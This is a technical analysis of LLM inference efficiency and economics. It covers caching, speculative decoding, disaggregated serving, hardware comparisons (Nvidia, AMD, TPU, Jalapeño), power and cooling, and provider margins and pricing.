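Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. With prefix caching, the server stores the keys and values it computes for each request. For a new request, it loads those for the longest stored beginning that matches and runs prefill only on the rest. This shortens the wait for the first token and saves energy. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that it cuts the energy used by a Copilot request by 63%.

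A new prompt has to match the cached one from the first token, so if an application puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the server can't reuse anything after it. The server also has to delete old caches when storage runs out, and if a user returns after that, it has to run the full prefill again.

Compact caches ease the storage problem. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions has about 142,000 input tokens, whose cache would take up 47 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 70B's format but only 0.13 gigabytes at 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek stores the caches of shared prefixes on disk. For V4.1-Flash, it no longer includes the separate cache for the most recent tokens, and approximately reconstructs missing parts by reprocessing a short stretch of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that this loses almost no quality and helps reduce the stored data to about an eighth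 of what V4-Flash needs.

Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that prefix caching can change the text a model generates, which matters to anyone who needs reproducible results.

### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

Ordinary decoding reads all the active weights to produce one token per user. Speculative decoding tries to get several tokens from each read:

1. A cheap "drafter" guesses the next few tokens.
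2. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with, and adds one token of its own.

Speculative decoding does not reduce answer quality when the checking is exact, because the main model accepts or rejects each token the drafter proposes. The drafter can be a separate small model or a simple search for repeated phrases in the text. In multi-token prediction, the drafter is a small extra part of the main model that the developer trains along with the rest.

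If the drafter guesses k tokens and each has the same independent chance p of being right, the average number of tokens per check is

(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

With four guesses, this gives 3.4 tokens if each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, and 1.9 if each has a 50% chance. The gain depends on how much longer a check takes than an ordinary step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary step takes 20 milliseconds because of memory reads, and drafting takes 2. On a lightly loaded server, checking five positions per user takes 22 milliseconds, because the arithmetic units had time to spare. On a busy server, where arithmetic already takes 12 of the 20 milliseconds, the check takes 60 milliseconds because it requires five times as much arithmetic.

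| Milliseconds per token for each user | 80% of guesses right | 50% of guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Without speculation | 20 | 20 |
| Lightly loaded server, 24 ms per round | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Busy server, 62 ms per round | 18.4 | 32 |

The same drafter can therefore nearly triple the speed of one server and slow another down. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in energy use when they tested five types of drafter on 11 models. With one request at a time, the best drafter for each model saved a median of 54% of the energy per token. With 64 simultaneous requests, the best drafters still saved 15–52%, but several others increased energy use.

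Much of this is due to the number of tokens the model has to check. Some drafters propose 15 tokens at a time, so the model checks 16 positions per user. With 64 users, that is 1,024 positions per step, far more than the roughly 300 at which an H100 has no spare arithmetic capacity. With four positions per user, the model checks only 256. In the tests, short drafts began to outperform long ones as the batch grew.

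The benefit of speculative decoding also depends on the text. One drafter for a coding model yielded 5.9 tokens per check on code, but 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation. At 64 requests, it saved 51% of the energy on code but wasted energy on conversation. Acceptance of drafted tokens also dropped when Ma and colleagues switched from English news to Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from speculative decoding when there are few users, because each guessed token can use different experts, so more weights must be read. Searching for repeated phrases is the drafting method that needs the least computation, but it increased energy use on every mixture-of-experts model that Ma and colleagues tested with one request at a time. Speculative decoding can also increase energy use even when it produces answers faster. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative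 Decoding Strategies* (2026) found this with two methods on the older model Vicuna-13B.

Multi-token prediction can save more money than the number of tokens per check suggests. Patel and colleagues report that it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, counting input and output. In another test, on Nvidia's GB300 with 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and 150 tokens per second for each user, the cost fell from $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21.

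No drafter in these tests gets 21 tokens per check. The reduction is so large because the comparison holds each user's speed constant. At 150 tokens per second, a server without speculation must finish a step every 6.7 milliseconds, which leaves time for only a small batch. If each step yields 2.5 tokens on average, the server has almost 17 milliseconds per step and can serve many more users at once. Multi-token prediction saves less at lower speeds, where the batch is already large.

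These tests used synthetic text, though Patel and colleagues checked that the acceptance rates closely resembled those on MTBench, a set of conversation questions. A service with less predictable text would save less.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When one GPU handles both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay the answers already in progress. The simplest remedy is chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into pieces and runs them between decode steps. A more thorough remedy is to have one group of machines process the prompt and send the finished KV cache over the network to a second group, which generates the answer.

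The operator can then size and configure each group for its own job. In tests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Patel and colleagues used up to four prefill instances for each decode instance to maximize total output. They used three or four decode instances for each prefill instance to give each user a high speed.

*From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) collects results from the research systems that introduced this separation. Splitwise achieved 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost in one design, and 2.35 times the throughput at the same cost and power in another. DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests. According to vLLM's documentation, separation does not in itself raise throughput. DistServe's result is compatible with this because it required more than 90% of requests to meet a time limit. With such a limit, removing delays lets a system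 handle many more requests even if its maximum throughput barely changes.

The main drawback of separating prefill from decode is that the cache has to be moved between machines. For DeepSeek R1, an 8,192-token prompt produces about 500 megabytes of cache, which takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to send over a typical connection of 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache would be 2.7 gigabytes. Conversations require repeated transfers. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls separation the industry standard, but notes that in the usual design the decode machines cannot send anything back, so each new turn has to go through the prefill machines and the transfer again. One remedy is to let the decode machines process the short additions to the prompt themselves.

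*RAPID-Serve* (2026) warns that separation can be counterproductive with one or a few nodes, and that it helps less with smaller models and with workloads that generate long answers.

### Routing and shorter reasoning

Routing sends easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one. A small classifier usually reads each request first and predicts which model it needs. If the small model costs a tenth as much per request and receives 70% of them, the average cost falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 of the original, a 2.7-fold saving. If the small model fails on a tenth of its requests and the large one has to repeat them, the cost rises to 0.44 and the saving shrinks to 2.3-fold.

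Oviedo and colleagues cite routers that cut costs by a factor of 2 to 4 while keeping 97% of the response quality. They estimate that switching off reasoning when a question doesn't need it can save a factor of 5 or more, because the answers are much shorter. Some reasoning models can also control the length of their reasoning, which has cut token use by up to 40% while maintaining good accuracy.

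A router can send a request to the wrong model, and the loss of quality may fall mostly on the hardest requests, which is difficult to see in an average. Spreading traffic over several models can also leave each with smaller batches. Google's data point to this risk, since prompts sent to little-used models are among those with disproportionately high energy use.

### When shorter prompts lengthen the answers

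Prompt compression uses a small model to delete words that seem unimportant before the main model processes the prompt. This should save prefill work and cache memory. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) tested it on programming, mathematics and knowledge questions, using the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat.

| Share of prompt kept | Correct answers | Estimated energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Estimated energy, GPT-4o-mini |
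|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | – | – |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

When prompts were cut to 30% of their original length, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798. An output token takes more energy than an input token, so the longer answers added many times more energy use than the shorter prompts saved.

The token counts are better evidence than the energy figures, which Johnson calculated with a formula instead of measuring. The result for GPT-4o-mini works out to about 0.0003 joules per output token, less than a hundredth of the lowest value that Ma and colleagues measured for a model with only 4 billion parameters. The absolute values therefore cannot be right, and the percentage changes in energy mostly reflect the changes in token counts. Both models are also old, and they failed most of the questions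 even with full prompts. However, the experiment shows that operators who compress prompts should monitor the length and accuracy of answers. Gentler compression of long, repetitive documents could still be worthwhile.

Compressing a prompt also takes time. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) found that running the compressor model took only about 5% of that time, and processing its output took most of the rest. Running the compressor on a faster chip would therefore barely shorten the delay.

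### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Oviedo and colleagues grouped the improvements they expected in the next generation of models and hardware into three categories. They applied each one separately to their estimate for models with more than 200 billion parameters:

| Improvement | Assumed gain | Median watt-hours per ordinary query |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.31 |
| Hardware and data centre | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 |
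| Serving software and routing | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 |
| Model | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 |

Oviedo and colleagues estimate a total reduction by a factor of 8 to 20, compared with the 125 that multiplying the highest values would give. Their cautious case multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2 for serving and 2.5 for the model to get about 8, and their optimistic case multiplies 2, 2.5 and 4 to get 20. Without the hardware gains, serving software and model design account for a factor of 5 to 10.

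The total is lower partly because the savings from several methods overlap. Batching and speculative decoding both spread each read of the model's weights over more tokens. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a single request with speculation used as little energy per token as two to eight requests batched without it, so a service running full batches already has much of the saving that speculation offers.

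Methods can also compete for memory. Some layers of Qwen3.6-27B keep a running summary of the text instead of a cache, and the software must save a copy of this summary for every guessed token so that it can go back if a guess is wrong. With a drafter that used 16 positions per user, the model could not start on an H100 at a batch size of 16, although it ran at that size without speculation.

A change in the serving set-up can remove most of the benefit of an earlier energy-saving setting. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes a limit on GPU power and clock speed that increased tokens per joule by 44% for a 70-billion-parameter model. After the operator moved prefill and decode to separate machines, the same limit increased tokens per joule by only 4%.

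Immature software is another obstacle. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 when it combined separate prefill with 8-bit numbers, but fell far behind when it combined separate prefill with 4-bit numbers. Separate prefill and 4-bit numbers each worked reasonably well alone.

The estimate of 8 to 20 is thus a judgement about how far published gains overlap, and those gains come from studies with different baselines. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies and found that researchers evaluate the trade-offs between energy, speed and accuracy inconsistently. The review excluded several others that claimed better efficiency without measuring energy.

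Even modest efficiency gains would offset most of the energy added by a large increase in reasoning queries. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours if none were long reasoning queries, and 1.7 if a tenth were. Efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times would cut the 1.7 gigawatt-hours to 0.8.

### Google's 33-fold reduction

The largest reported gain in a real service comes from Google. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of the machines, which multiply to about 32. They name mixture-of-experts designs, quantisation, distillation and speculative decoding among the causes, but do not divide the factor of 23 among them.

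The result implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is more than twice the widely criticised estimate of 3 watt-hours for ChatGPT in 2023, and about twice Microsoft's estimate for a reasoning query with 5,000 output tokens. The starting point was therefore unusually high, possibly because of a very large model or poorly filled batches.

Google's median could also exaggerate the fall, because it is the average energy per prompt of whichever model handles the middle prompt. Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that Google had only two models in both years, one using 7.9 watt-hours per prompt and the other 0.24. If the second model's share of prompts rose from 45% to 55%, the median would fall 33-fold, but the mean would fall only 17%, from 4.5 to 3.7 watt-hours.

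The real change was surely more complicated, since Google introduced new models during the year. But moving most users to a distilled Flash model would count as a "model improvement" in Google's breakdown and would have a similar effect on the median. It would save energy on every prompt the smaller model answers. But the median would reflect little of the energy used on prompts that still go to large models, which may account for much of the total.

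It would be hard to explain a factor of 23 with the methods above if the kind of model and its quality had stayed the same. Replacing a large, inefficient model with a small, distilled mixture-of-experts model could achieve it, so a change in which model served the median prompt probably accounts for much of the fall. Nobody outside Google can calculate how much, because the company has not published the share of prompts each model handled or the mean energy per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues cite the 33-fold reduction as consistent with their range of 8 to 20, but it is weak support because the median can jump when traffic shifts between models.

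## How far do chips and data centres cut the cost?

Moving from one Nvidia generation to the next cut the energy per token by about a third at modest speeds per user. A newer chip can deliver ten to a hundred times as much output per watt at speeds the older chip can barely reach. Better cooling and power delivery save less energy, because the most efficient data centres already add less than a tenth to the energy their computers use.

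### What changes between generations

A new accelerator can have faster arithmetic, larger or faster memory, circuits for shorter number formats, and faster links to other chips. These seldom improve by the same factor. StorageReview lists the specifications of Google's TPUs, and the last two rows of the table follow from them:

| | TPU v5e | TPU v6e | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 197 | 918 | 2,300 |
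| Memory, gigabytes | 16 | 32 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the arithmetic limit | 246 | 574 | 311 |
| Milliseconds to read the whole memory | 20 | 20 | 26 |

The v6e had 4.7 times the arithmetic rate of the v5e but only twice the bandwidth, so decoding in small batches could become at most twice as fast. The v7, also called Ironwood, has six times the memory of the v6e and 4.6 times the bandwidth, but only 2.5 times the arithmetic rate. Google designed it for reasoning models, whose long answers fill the memory with KV caches.

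Arithmetic rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a chip's value for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

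Links between GPUs matter most for large mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary server joins eight GPUs, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server, although both belong to the same Blackwell generation. At 130 tokens per second, batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle, so the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token.

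### The B200 against the H100 at equal speed

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation. For each model and task, they limited the median time between tokens to 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds and looked for the configuration of each GPU that met the limit with the least energy. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%.

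The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The largest saving was for Qwen 3 235B. At 16 bits, its weights would take up 470 of the 640 gigabytes on a node of eight H100s, so the B200's larger memory probably explains much of that saving.

The H100 beat the B200 mostly at the 50-millisecond limit. Two H100s running Qwen 3 30B could handle a batch of 128 within that limit, while a single B200 could handle only 64, so the H100s used less energy per token. The paper gives their saving as 53%, which would mean that the B200 used more than twice as much energy. It is unclear whether that figure is correct or the B200 actually used 53% more.

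The B200 saved a median of only 15% on images and 4% on video. Diffusion models depend mainly on arithmetic, so they gain little from extra memory, and a small image model leaves part of a B200 unused.

### Where a factor of 50 comes from

Nvidia, citing SemiAnalysis data, claims that its GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the Hopper generation. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported a ratio of up to 100 for a GB300 rack against H100s. If that ratio is per GPU, it fits Nvidia's claim, because a GB300 has twice the H100's rated power.

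| | Chung and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newer hardware | B200s in ordinary servers | GB200 and GB300 racks |
| Models | Many, small and large | DeepSeek R1, a very large mixture-of-experts model |
| Number format | Same on both GPUs | 4-bit against 8-bit (100 times), or 8-bit on both (65 times) |
| Speed per user | At least 4, 10 or 20 tokens per second | 75 tokens per second (GB200, 55 times) |
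| Figure reported | Median | Maximum |
| Gain | 1.5 times the tokens per joule | Up to 55–100 times the throughput |

The speed demanded for each user is probably the main reason for the difference. As an older system approaches its top speed, its batch shrinks to a few requests and its throughput falls sharply, while a newer system can still run a large batch at that speed. The rack's links also help. The number format accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, the ratio of 100 to 65. The H100s also used separate prefill, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the difference.

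OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño, its first inference chip, show how much this matters. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the same measurements give very different ratios depending on the speed at which they are compared:

| Throughput per kilowatt, Jalapeño divided by Nvidia | Each chip at its highest throughput | At the Nvidia chip's top speed per user |
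|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, against GB200 | 1.9 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | 1.7 | 104 |
| Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | 1.5 | 56 |

On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 had to give up 99% of its throughput to reach 169 tokens per second for each user, while Jalapeño gave up 38% at that speed. Both columns are correct, but an operator of a cheap service with large batches would see a gain close to the one in the first column.

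Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, shows a similar spread. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a system with 72 Vera Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300 in September's MLPerf round. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported a more than tenfold gain per kilowatt from provisional results in the new MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, which replays coding and office work by agents. The model was Kimi K3, and each user had to receive at least 50 tokens per second:

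| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56 | 50 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Joules per token | 27 | 2.4 |

The gain is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per GPU. The GB300 system was handling only one request per GPU, so it was probably near the steep end of its curve. The two power figures may also cover different equipment, since the GB300 figure comes to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the chip's own rating of 1.4 kilowatts.

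Throughput also varies widely on a single type of system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites Vera Rubin results of 804 tokens per second with 5 requests at once and 48,929 with 1,536. With the larger number of requests, the speed for each user fell from 161 to 32 tokens per second, and the time within which 90% of requests got their first token rose from 0.2 to 9.2 seconds.

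### AMD, Google and OpenAI against Nvidia

In February tests, Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X was close to Nvidia's B200 at 8 bits, and slightly ahead at some middle speeds, when both ran the open serving program SGLang. The B200 was ahead when it ran Nvidia's own software, TensorRT-LLM. At 4 bits with separate prefill, the MI355X matched the B200 only when it used multi-token prediction and the B200 did not, and only between about 60 and 120 tokens per second per user.

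Such rankings can become outdated quickly. AMD's software improved by up to a factor of two between December and January. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, software alone raised the GB300's throughput by up to 2.7 times between two MLPerf rounds, more than the 95% gain from Vera Rubin's new hardware in September.

Google's TPU v7 competes mainly on price. In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first third-party inference results for the chip in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5 at 8 bits, with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and based costs on what a large company would pay to buy and run each chip.

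| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | 0.181 | 0.222 | 0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token with 256 requests | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

At 20 tokens per second, the TPU produced 5% more tokens than the B200 but 50% more per dollar, mostly because it costs less per hour. Google itself gets 77% more tokens per dollar because it pays about $1.03 per chip-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*. An outside buyer pays about $1.21, calculated from the two per-dollar figures.

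The comparison left out 4-bit numbers, speculative decoding and separate prefill. The TPU v7 has no 4-bit arithmetic circuits, so Nvidia keeps its lead in that format. At medium response times, a GB300 rack with separate prefill delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than TPUs without separate prefill. These omissions affect cost more than the choice of chip does. The B200's $0.222 is five times the $0.044 that SemiAnalysis later gave for the same model, chip and speed with its full set of optimisations.

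Jalapeño's results are harder to convert into dollars because OpenAI has not published the chip's cost. OpenAI compared the chips by dividing throughput by rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, the GB300 had about 20% higher peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 and 30% higher on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts in the tests, so if the GB300 ran closer to its rating, Jalapeño's advantage in actual energy could be larger than the table shows. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that OpenAI ran the tests itself, against a chip that Nvidia had already superseded.

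### Reading MLPerf results

MLPerf fixes the models and rules, but each company chooses which tests to enter and how many chips to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) therefore calls April's results only partly comparable. Google has skipped some rounds entirely, and Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that it did not enter the TPU v7 in April.

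In September's round, version 6.1, AMD had the highest throughput on DeepSeek R1 with a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs. Nvidia's largest systems had 288 GPUs, so the result is weak evidence of which chip is better. Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs, and AMD's hardware beat the GB200 on the older Llama 2 70B.

AMD has since claimed the lead in throughput per chip. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports AMD's claim that its new MI455X reaches 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1, up to 30% above Vera Rubin's published result. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar. The throughput figure comes from MLPerf's "offline" test, which sets no limit on response time, so it applies better to overnight batch jobs than to a chatbot.

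MLPerf also has a power benchmark, but Chung and colleagues criticise it for covering too few models and tasks to show how much energy use varies.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

Some companies avoid the memory bottleneck by storing the weights on the processor, in a fast type of memory called SRAM. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut many chips. According to SemiAnalysis, this processor holds 44 gigabytes and can read 21 petabytes per second. It could therefore read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds, roughly 10,000 times faster than a GPU reads its own. Groq, whose design Nvidia now also sells, plans every data movement in advance, so its chip wastes little time on scheduling.

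SemiAnalysis notes that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits faster for one user than any eight-GPU node can. A node of eight B200s reads 64 terabytes per second from memory, which limits such a model to 457 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding. Better software can approach that limit but cannot raise it.

The drawback is limited memory. That model's 140 gigabytes of weights need four wafers, leaving 36 gigabytes for caches. With 8,000 tokens of context, the cache of Llama 3.1 70B takes up 2.6 gigabytes per user, so only 13 users would fit, compared with 190 on a node of eight H100s. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, would need 17 wafers for its weights alone at 8 bits, while eight B200s have almost twice the memory those weights require. An operator has to buy all the wafers before serving the first customer, and few customers can share them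 at once, which makes each token expensive.

### A fast mode on ordinary GPUs

TileRT, which runs the whole decode process as one continuous program for a single user, gets some of the same speed from GPUs. It also assigns different jobs to different GPUs. For GLM-5.1, one GPU selects which earlier tokens the model should read, and the other seven do the main attention work.

With 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user on eight B200s, while the best conventional result was 181. The fairest cost comparison is with a GB300 rack serving 12 requests at 154 tokens per second each. At the large owner's hourly rates:

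- TileRT, 160 tokens per second per GPU: $1.73 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 160) = $3.00 per million tokens
- GB300 rack, 240 tokens per second per GPU: $2.31 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 240) = $2.67 per million tokens

TileRT more than doubles the user's speed and costs about 12% more. But SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving GLM 5.1 on a GB200 at $0.052 per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens per second, so the fast mode costs almost 60 times as much as ordinary service.

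It is also less flexible. As of August 2026, the software supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. Engineers have to redo much of the compilation when a new model uses a different attention or routing design.

TileRT's main attraction for an operator is that the same GPUs can be switched back to normal requests. One group of machines can do the prefill for both fast and normal requests, and the operator can move decode nodes between the two services as demand changes. Specialised chips would sit idle if too few customers paid for speed. The phone maker Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai both run TileRT in production.

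### Power caps and clock limits

A GPU's dynamic power rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Lower clock speeds also allow lower voltages, so slowing the chip slightly can cut power by a larger percentage than it cuts clock speed. During decode, the arithmetic units sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so a slower clock may barely slow generation.

Luo and colleagues tested power caps of 300 to 600 watts on each of their server's two GPUs. With one reasoning request at a time, the GPUs drew about 420 watts each, and the server produced about 48 tokens per second at every cap from 400 watts up. At 300 watts, speed fell by a factor of 3.1 while the rest of the server kept drawing nearly the same power, so energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts.

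For batched chat at four requests per second, a 300-watt power cap used the least energy of the caps tested, at 1.167 joules per token compared with 1.215 at 400 watts. That 4% saving may just be variation between runs, because the same load took 1.147 joules per token in the main experiment. An operator therefore has to tune the cap for each workload, and again after changing the serving set-up.

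Power caps are more useful for planning. An operator who reserves 600 watts per GPU needs about 1,820 watts for this server, including its other parts. With a 400-watt cap, 1,420 watts is enough. The same electrical supply could then power 28% more servers without slowing this reasoning workload.

### Cooling and reserve machines

Lowering a data centre's PUE from 1.45, the US average used in CLEER, to Google's 1.09 would cut total energy by a quarter. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 8%.

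PUE also counts some cooling energy as computing energy. The fans inside Luo and colleagues' server, for example, drew an estimated 133 of its 1,406 watts. If liquid cooling replaced these fans in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10, and its pumps used no more power than the existing cooling equipment, total energy use would fall by about 9%. But the PUE would rise slightly, to 1.11, because the computers would use less energy while the overhead stayed the same.

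Reserve capacity wastes energy because lightly used machines still draw a lot of power. When Luo and colleagues cut the load from 16 requests per second to one, output fell by 73% but the server's power fell by only 14%, so each token took 3.2 times as much energy. Operators can run requests on fewer machines and switch the others off, but they need some ready for sudden peaks and failures. At Google, idle machines accounted for about a twelfth of the energy of the median prompt.

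### Why tokens per megawatt matter more than the electricity bill

Electricity is only about 7% of what a large owner pays to run an accelerator, so saving energy barely lowers the cost of a token. Saving energy is worth much more to an owner who cannot get enough power. Chung and colleagues note that new power sources take years to plan, approve and build. SemiAnalysis reports that data-centre power currently limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue".

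The value of a scarce megawatt-hour can be estimated from the H100 figures. Including its share of the server's power and a PUE of 1.2, each GPU uses about 1.08 kilowatts, so a megawatt-hour runs 926 GPUs for an hour. The electricity costs $80 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The GPUs earn $2,537 at the market rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the large owner's full cost is $1,083 at $1.17 per GPU-hour. An owner with customers waiting would therefore lose $1,454 by going without the megawatt-hour, or 18 times the price of the electricity.

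The same improvement can therefore look trivial or very large:

| Improvement | Saving on the owner's cost through the electricity bill | Extra output from a fixed power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 35% less energy per token | About 2.5% | 54% |
| PUE from 1.45 to 1.09 | About 2% | 33% |

The owner gets the extra output only by buying more accelerators to use the power saved. The gain from a lower PUE may also be smaller in practice, since PUE is an annual average and the grid connection has to cover the hottest day.

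Scarce power also changes when it makes sense to retire old chips. An owner with no spare power has to compare an old chip's rental income with what a newer chip could earn from the same kilowatts, as well as with its electricity and upkeep, and may replace hardware that is still profitable.

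## Do providers make money on the models they serve?

Large providers usually charge more for a model's output than they spend on generating it. Whether they make a profit overall depends on their other costs, mainly serving free users and training new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue but still had an operating loss. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue.

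### What the prices pay for

Providers charge more for output than for input, roughly in line with the difference in cost between decode and prefill. In early 2025, DeepSeek's list price for R1 input averaged $0.32 per million tokens across cached and new input, about five times the estimated cost of $0.06. Its output price was $2.19 per million tokens, about seven times the estimated cost of $0.30.

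Cached input has the lowest price because the server skips the prefill, and this price matters most to people who use agents. At R1's prices, the median coding request in SemiAnalysis' AgentX recordings would cost 2.1 cents if the server still had all the repeated text in its cache:

- about 140,900 cached input tokens at $0.14 per million: 1.97 cents
- about 1,100 new input tokens at $0.55 per million: 0.06 cents
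- 444 output tokens at $2.19 per million: 0.10 cents

Without the discount for cached input, the same request would cost 7.9 cents.

The cost of generating output tokens varies widely with context length, even when a provider charges a single price for them. On the node of eight H100s described earlier, a million output tokens cost at least $0.14 with 2,000 tokens of context per user and $9 with 128,000. Customers with long contexts pay for more input, but customers with short contexts may still subsidise them if the output price is flat.

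Providers offer discounts to customers who can wait, which helps fill machines that would otherwise be idle. Any overnight job that brings in more than the cost of the extra electricity it uses adds to profit. Fast modes cost more because fewer users share each step.

Large customers can also get a discount by promising to spend a minimum amount. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic offers lower token rates in return for multi-year contracts that customers cannot cancel. Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity years ahead, so a guaranteed minimum reduces its risk of paying for unused machines.

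According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same list price in late November 2026, with a top price of $40, presumably per million output tokens. The large open models in SemiAnalysis' tests cost between $0.40 and about $13 to run per million output tokens, including the accompanying input. The difference doesn't show Anthropic's or OpenAI's profit margin, because neither company discloses the size of its models or how fully it loads its machines.

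### Subscriptions and their limits

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, typically $20 to $200, and can use the service up to a limit. SemiAnalysis tested these limits in October and, according to Parekh's summary, found that a $200 plan from Anthropic included about five times as much use, valued at per-token prices, as a $200 plan from OpenAI.

This doesn't show that Anthropic loses money on its plans, because the per-token price is well above the cost. The break-even point is:

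use at list prices = subscription price / (1 − gross margin on list prices)

With a margin of 85%, a $200 subscriber could use $1,333 worth of tokens before the serving cost exceeded the subscription price. With a margin of 33%, the limit would be $299. Most subscribers probably stay well below their limits, so light users help pay for heavy ones.

At the companies that buy from Anthropic, the top 5% of users spend an average of $1,500 a month each ($18,000 a year), according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis staff. Users who don't use the coding agent Claude Code spend less than $75 a month. Without usage limits, a few heavy users could use up the profit from many light ones.

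### Three margins for one company

Companies and analysts disagree about which costs to subtract when calculating gross margin. In an invented example, a company has revenue of $100 million and spends $30 million on inference for paying customers, $30 million on inference for free users and $70 million on computing for training and research.

| Costs subtracted | Amount left | Margin |
|---|---|---|
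| Inference for paying customers | $70 million | 70% |
| All inference | $40 million | 40% |
| All inference, training and research | −$30 million | −30% |

The 70% margin helps show whether another paying customer would add to profit. The 40% margin shows whether the whole service covers its running costs. At −30%, the company needs money from investors even before it pays salaries.

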